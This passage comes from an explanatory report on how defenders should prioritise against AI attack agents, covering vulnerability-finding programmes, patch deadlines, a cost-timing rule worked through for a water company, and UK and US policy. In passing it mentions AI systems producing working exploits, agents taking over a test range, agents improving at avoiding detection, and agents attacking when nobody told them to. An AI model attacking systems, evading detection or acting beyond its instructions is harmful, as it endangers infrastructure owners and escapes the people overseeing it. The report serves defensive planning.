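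The real backlog is smaller because many of the reports don't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without outside review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed flaws, all minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

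Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real flaws, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, later found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, compared with 629 on its dashboard. Some of the gap may be because Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends.

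Organisations that fix their own code do much better, because they don't have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the speed with which Claude Security's customers fix flaws to this advantage.

The British government's results are also encouraging. Its first pilot scanned the public code of nine organisations and spent £13,000 on AI tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that a well-designed process mattered more than the choice of model. Most defenders could therefore do this work without access to a restricted model.

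That pilot appears to have been the first part of Project Dromos, which found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that departments had fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie*, cites parliamentary documents stating that two pilots "identified and helped to fix" 1,352 vulnerabilities, which doesn't make clear whether departments have fixed them all.

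### Machine-checked proofs

Developers can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of searching for flaws one at a time. They state a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and write a proof that the program has this property for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step.

Proving software correct used to be too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write much of such a proof, and their fabrications do little harm because the proof checker rejects any invalid step.

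Proofs suit software libraries, which are often small and reused by thousands of other programs. Proofs could remove a large class of flaws, since most of the flaws Anthropic has published by name are memory errors. But a proof covers only the property the developers chose to state. A library with perfect memory handling can still let the wrong person log in, and a proof about a refrigeration controller's code would not have changed its default password. A proof probably takes weeks or months for a small library and years for a large existing system, and every user still has to install the proved version.

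### Why defenders can't automate as freely

A mistake by a defender's agent may disconnect a hospital's records or stop a warehouse, while a mistake by an attacker's agent usually loses the attacker a few dollars. Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and thinks automated defence may struggle to keep up.

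False alarms make this problem worse. Suppose the food distributor gets 1,000 serious alerts a year and ten of them are real attacks, each of which would cost $100,000. If an agent shuts down the ordering system after every alert, and each false alarm costs $5,000 in lost business, the false alarms cost almost $5 million to prevent at most $1 million in damage. If the agent instead locks one employee's account for an hour, at a cost of $50, the false alarms cost about $50,000, and stopping even half of the attacks would prevent $500,000 in damage.

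The NCSC likewise proposes that defenders estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky ones first, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system. Chismon wants research into ways of proving that an action is safe. For example, if AI could identify every route that legitimate customers use to connect to a service, an agent could block all other routes without cutting those customers off.

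Britain also plans a national system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record, one set of AI agents would look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and another would defend it, and the organisations that own the systems would control both. The NCSC thinks AI will eventually be the best defence against offensive frameworks, but Chismon warns organisations not to wait for it.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

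Defenders have a large advantage in the long run because a developer can fix a flaw once for everyone, while an attacker has to exploit it on each victim's system. Developers can also search their code for flaws before they release it, when attackers can't yet exploit them. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

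Whether that happens depends partly on how many flaws there are and whether attackers find the same ones as defenders. In October 2026, an OpenAI system produced 948 working exploits for Linux at a cost of about $1.2 million. Each could give someone who already had a foothold on a computer full control of it. With so many flaws, fixing most of them may not be enough. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in a product and an attacker finds ten at random, the chance that at least one is still unfixed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they have fixed 99%, the chance is about 10%.

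If attackers' models tend to find the same flaws as defenders' models, though, each fix removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have used. There is some evidence of this overlap. Three teams separately found the PHP flaws disclosed in October, and the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, have several times seen another researcher independently discover a flaw that AI had already found. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because a flaw that two researchers can find is unlikely to stay secret for long.

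How quickly fixes are installed matters at least as much. Even a perfect fix can't protect a server that nobody updates, and many servers running old versions of PHP are in that position. Better code also can't stop agents that get in through default passwords.

AI therefore probably already favours defenders in products that update themselves and whose developers use AI well, such as the main web browsers. It probably favours attackers against organisations with old equipment and few staff, and will for at least the next few years. In 2025 the NCSC thought it almost certain that there would be a divide between those who kept pace and a large number who did not, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The best sign of a lasting shift towards defenders would be most owners installing fixes before attackers start to exploit the flaws.

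## What should defenders do first, and by when?

Defenders should start now on any measure that will take at least as long to put in place as attackers will take to get the capability it protects against. Among those measures, they should start with the ones that remove the most risk per pound. So most organisations should first disconnect exposed systems and replace weak logins, because attackers with free frameworks already exploit both. Some slow projects, such as separating control networks, should therefore also start well before anyone has seen the attacks they would stop.

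### Mosca's inequality

The timing part of this rule comes from cryptography. A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so organisations need to replace that encryption before such a computer exists. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave them a test for whether they are already late:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years it takes to replace the encryption, and z is how many years remain until the quantum computer arrives. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs eight years to replace its encryption. If the computer arrives in 15 years, the hospital is already too late to protect some of its data. The secrecy period matters because a spy can copy encrypted traffic today and store it until the quantum computer can decrypt it.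 Nobody knows z, but Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031.

The equivalent test for attack agents is simpler:

L ≥ T

L is the lead time of a defensive measure, and T is the time until the relevant actor has the capability. If L is shorter than T, the defender can wait up to T − L before starting.

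There is no x because nobody can use a 2028 agent to break into a network as it stood in 2026. The closest equivalent is an intruder who gets in before the measure is ready and stays afterwards, so a defender who finishes late also has to search for intruders.

T also depends on the actor, whereas Mosca's test usually has one z for everyone. A leading state may have a new capability months before a criminal group does. For default passwords on exposed systems, T is already zero. Defenders also have to repeat the test, because defences against agents only lower the odds of a break-in and agents keep improving, whereas new encryption should protect new data for a long time.

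### Five measures for a water company

Suppose a regional water company already has tested backups, buys monitoring as a service, and is considering five more measures. All the figures are invented. The yearly savings are net of running costs and apply once the relevant attackers have the capability.

| Measure | Attackers it mainly stops | Cost | Lead time | Loss avoided per year | Per £1 spent |
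|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take exposed controllers and unused services off the internet | Anyone with today's frameworks | £30,000 | 1 month | £240,000 | £8.00 |
| Passkeys and separate administrator accounts | Anyone with today's frameworks | £150,000 | 4 months | £450,000 | £3.00 |
| Software that isolates suspicious computers automatically | Criminals with agents as good as GPT-6 Astra | £400,000 | 9 months | £600,000 | £1.50 |
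| Separate control network | Criminals with agents as good as GPT-6 Astra | £2 million | 30 months | £1.6 million | £0.80 |
| New billing system to replace an old one | Criminals with agents as good as GPT-6 Astra | £3 million | 48 months | £600,000 | £0.20 |

The company doesn't know when criminals will have Astra-level agents. Its early date is June 2027, within the range estimated earlier for organised criminals. Its late date is December 2028, in case open-weight models take much longer to match Astra than they took to match Mythos Preview. Starting in December 2026, the rule gives this order:

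| Measure | Early date (June 2027) | Late date (December 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet | Urgent, 1st | Urgent, 1st |
| Passkeys and administrator accounts | Urgent, 2nd | Urgent, 2nd |
| Automatic isolation | Urgent, 3rd; ready three months late | Can wait until March 2028 |
| Separate control network | Urgent, 4th; ready two years late | Urgent, 3rd; ready six months late |
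| New billing system | Urgent, 5th; ready three and a half years late | Urgent, 4th; ready two years late |

Disconnection and better logins come first whichever date is right. Work on the control network is also urgent on either date, but the company doesn't have to commit £2 million this month. It can start by surveying which systems need to communicate with each other, which costs far less and has to be done in any case.

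The timing test alone can't set priorities, as the billing system shows. Work on the billing system is urgent on both dates but saves only 20p a year for each pound spent, so the company should probably restrict access to the old system and spend the money elsewhere first.

Only the decision about when to buy the isolation software depends on which date is right. If the company buys it now and the late date is right, it pays £125,000 for 15 months of running costs, at £100,000 a year, and gets little benefit. If it waits until March 2028 and the early date is right, it goes without the software for 15 extra months and loses £750,000. Buying now is better if the early date has more than a one-in-seven chance of being right (125 ÷ 875). NCSC thinks open-weight models will likely reach Astra's level during 2027, so the company should probably buy now.

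The savings also overlap. If better logins stop half of all attacks and isolation independently stops half, the two together stop 75%, so adding isolation after better logins stops only half as many attacks as isolation would alone. The company should recalculate the remaining savings after each purchase.

### When a measure will be late

The control network will be late on either date, so the company needs something to cover the gap. On the early date, the gap lasts two years and expected losses are £3.2 million. A temporary gateway that costs £150,000 and halves the losses would save £1.6 million on the early date and £400,000 on the late one, so it is worth buying in both cases.

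Disconnecting a system is often the quickest stopgap. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that during the PHP emergency, CISA told organisations that couldn't update immediately to take their PHP systems offline, and said a web firewall might give some protection in the meantime. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* recommends reducing internet access, especially for administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology.

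Patching a flaw late does not remove an intruder who has already got in. Travis Rosiek of the security firm Rubrik made this point about PHP in MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to assume that attackers may already have compromised old, exposed systems that nobody can patch or monitor, according to Diario TI (2026).

### Signs that release money

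A staged plan lets a company hold back some spending until it sees a warning sign. The water company's board could agree on this list in advance:

| Warning sign | Spending it releases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a product the company has online | Overtime and outside engineers to fix or disconnect it | Days |
| An agent attacks another water company | Practice in running the plant by hand; a temporary block on suppliers' remote access | Days |
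| Agents become much better at avoiding detection in tests | A search for hidden intruders; logs that an intruder cannot alter | Weeks to months |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy in some of its runs | Automatic isolation, if the company has not bought it | Nine months |
| A supplier announces the end of support for a product | A replacement project | Years |

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to put a defence in place before the danger arrives. Organised criminals may need at most three months to start using a new open-weight model, so a company that waits for such a model to solve Zero Energy before ordering software with a nine-month lead time could get it six months too late. It would need an earlier sign, such as an open-weight model getting partway through the range. This is another reason for the water company to buy now.

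The board should also decide how much money to release when each sign appears and who may spend it. If it approves spending only once a year and a sign appears just after the budget is set, defenders could wait almost 12 months for the money, which is longer than the software takes to install.

Yearly risk reviews are too slow for the same reason. At the recent rate of progress, agents' time horizon multiplies by about 1.6 between quarterly reviews and by almost six between yearly ones. A company that last reviewed its risks in June 2026 did so before ARTEX existed. Diario TI reports that Haigh advised organisations to reassess risks they had already accepted. Many will have accepted a weak point because no skilled attacker would bother with it, and that reasoning no longer holds.

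Governments often act only after an incident. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government after the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although the government has not identified them. The assessment is sensible, but waiting for an incident means that somebody has already suffered the damage.

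### British money in autumn 2026

The British government announced most of its new cyber spending in late October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describe the main items:

| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
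| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Defensive AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British firms |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to agents that nobody told to attack |
| Public-sector defences | £24 million | Advanced AI for protecting government bodies |

Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, according to techUK, so work on it is urgent on any plausible forecast, and nobody should rely on it for protection in 2027. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, welcomed the money but pointed out in Professional Security that the government hasn't said when the tools will be ready or how independently they will act.

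The vulnerability centre's value depends on whether it also gets flaws fixed, since finding them already takes few resources. The agentic security unit addresses a risk that has caused little recorded harm so far. The argument for setting it up early is that a government can't assemble experienced investigators in the middle of a serious incident.

The quickest measure, and one of the cheapest, is to subsidise basic security certificates for smaller businesses. On 3 November the government announced a 75% discount for them on Cyber Essentials, an official certificate, according to Infosecurity Magazine. They now pay between £80 and £125 plus tax, which implies a subsidy of £240 to £375 each. Cyber Shield's £60 million would pay for 160,000 to 250,000 such subsidies. But the certificate's price is often a small part of the cost, because a firm first has to do the security work, and the discount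 doesn't give it more staff to do it.

### American patching deadlines

CISA's directive of 10 June 2026 requires US federal civilian agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days by fixing the product, disabling it or removing it from the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026).

Agencies have to answer four questions about each flaw, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains:

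- Can people reach the affected system from outside?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The answers lead to a deadline of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. According to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a flaw gets three days if it is on the list, affects an exposed system, and lets attackers either automate the attack or take full control. Weekends count toward the deadline. The first three questions indicate how soon an attack is likely and the last indicates how bad it would be, so this is much the same rule as the water company's.

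PHP's maintainers released fixes for the flaws on 21 October, and CISA immediately urged everyone to install them. CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October, which gave agencies until 29 October. Amazon had seen attempted attacks on 17 October, four days before the fixes, so attackers had about 12 days before the deadline. An organisation that copies the three-day rule should start counting when a fix for an exposed system comes out.

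The directive also requires agencies to check for intruders in the most serious cases. Under CISA's guidance, agencies should decide within two hours of a flaw's listing whether it needs this check, save evidence from memory before patching, and submit a report within 72 hours. Most small companies couldn't do this without outside help.

CISA's directive gave federal civilian agencies 180 days to meet new patching deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. That period ends on 7 December 2026, the same day that FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, makes matching rules mandatory for suppliers (FedRAMP, 2026). The directive is only advice for everyone else.

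Hiring staff also takes time, as CISA's experience shows. The agency lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of President Trump's second term. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said it probably needed around 600 more and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). CISA has since added more than 200, but in September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance.

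### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

The IAPS researchers who defined the HACCA sort countermeasures into four layers. They describe their examples as starting points that still need testing.

| Layer | Examples | Who can act | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Protecting model weights; giving defenders early access | AI developers, governments | Attackers get the capability later |
| Defend | Automated search for flaws; safer AI-written code | Software makers, system owners | Attacks succeed less often |
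| Detect | Shared warning signs; decoys built for agents | System owners, security firms | Intruders have less time to do harm |
| Disrupt | Checks on who rents computing power or moves money; blocking attackers' networks | Governments, cloud companies, banks | Campaigns cost more and end sooner |

Delay is the only layer that directly changes T. If AI developers and governments held back Astra-level agents by three months, the water company's isolation software would be ready on time even on the early date, and every other organisation would also gain three months. The control network would still be 21 months late. Delay therefore helps most with measures that take months to complete, and it helps only if owners start them.

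The hardest attacker to disrupt is a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, where checks on computing power don't work. But the criminal still has to reach victims over a network and launder the ransom, so checks on payments can still work.

Owners such as the water company can do little about delay or disruption, which is a good reason for governments to pay for both rather than spend everything on helping owners defend themselves.

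### Basic security or AI defences?

The case for putting basic security first rests on how attackers get in now. CISA said in a 30 November alert that agentic AI frameworks add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, a senior vulnerability manager at the agency, says attackers are "still just walking in" with familiar tools. He also argues that most flaws can safely go unfixed, so teams should concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to exploit. On this view, AI defences are an expensive distraction for an organisation that still has default passwords.

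The main argument for AI defences is speed. John Harmon of the security firm Elastic cites company research which found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine. No team that relies on people reading alerts can reliably respond that quickly. Elastic sells security software, but independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Zero Energy had good basic security but nobody watching it, and the best agents took it over every time. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with NCSC, describes three uses for defensive AI: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

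Basic security should come first for nearly everyone in 2027, because it removes the routes open to the most attackers. Organisations that have already done the basics have more to gain from AI. They should usually start by using it to find flaws in their own systems, which is cheap and can't shut anything down by mistake.

### Critical infrastructure or the many weak organisations?

Defenders should arguably protect critical infrastructure first, because failures there can endanger lives and quickly spread to other services. States are already establishing footholds in it, and insurance can't replace a water supply. The IAPS researchers want governments to prioritize essential services that lack resources, such as utilities and healthcare providers.

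The opposite argument is that defenders should start where attackers can get in. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors. Some of the worst recent losses were at a car maker and at supermarkets, which are outside the usual list of critical services. There are also many such businesses. About 612,000 British businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025–26, according to IBTimes UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026).

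Essential services and the many weakly defended organisations need different kinds of help. A government can't send engineers to 612,000 businesses, but it can press a few dozen suppliers to remove default passwords and make their products install updates automatically. A water company has unusual equipment and needs engineers who know it. Direct grants should therefore go first to essential services that can't afford the work, while the weakly defended organisations gain more from safer products and cheap shared services.

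### Advice, legal duties and supplier liability

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up and easy to change. A law requiring a particular defence in 2026 might be out of date before courts had interpreted it, and companies might do only what an inspector checks. Voluntary uptake is also growing. According to techUK, Cyber Essentials certifications rose by almost 20% in a year.

But voluntary schemes mostly attract organisations that already care about security. More than 230 British businesses have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge. The breach survey covers about 1.4 million businesses (612,000 is 43% of that), so roughly one in 6,000 has signed. The pledge reaches somewhat further, because signatories can refer small suppliers for free certification.

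The stronger argument for legal duties is that owners don't bear all the harm their choices cause, as the attacks on supermarket refrigeration showed. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained that too many organisations rely on "tech on the cheap" and keep unsupported systems running for one more year. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring new sectors under regulation. The government is also considering strengthening it, for example by adding reporting of near misses involving AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

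Duties on owners work best when an inspector can check the result. An inspector can easily test "no control system may accept logins directly from the internet" from outside, while a rule to "maintain appropriate security" encourages owners to produce paperwork. Deadlines also have to allow for lead times, because a law that demanded a separate control network within six months would produce a poor one.

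Supplier liability would put the cost of a flaw on the company that can fix it for everybody. Horne blamed technology providers as well as owners for underinvesting in security. The European Union has gone furthest in this direction with its 2024 product liability directive, which counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it into national law. However, the directive compensates individuals and excludes property used only for business, so a supermarket could not use it to claim for spoiled stock.

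Critics of liability worry most about open-source software. PHP's small team of maintainers could not pay for damage across most of the web, and the threat of lawsuits might drive maintainers away. Suppliers might also end support for old products sooner, and courts would often struggle to decide whether the product or its owner's settings let the intruder in. Liability is easier to justify for commercial suppliers that ship products with default passwords or stop security fixes earlier than promised, because both failures are easy to prove and within the supplier's control.
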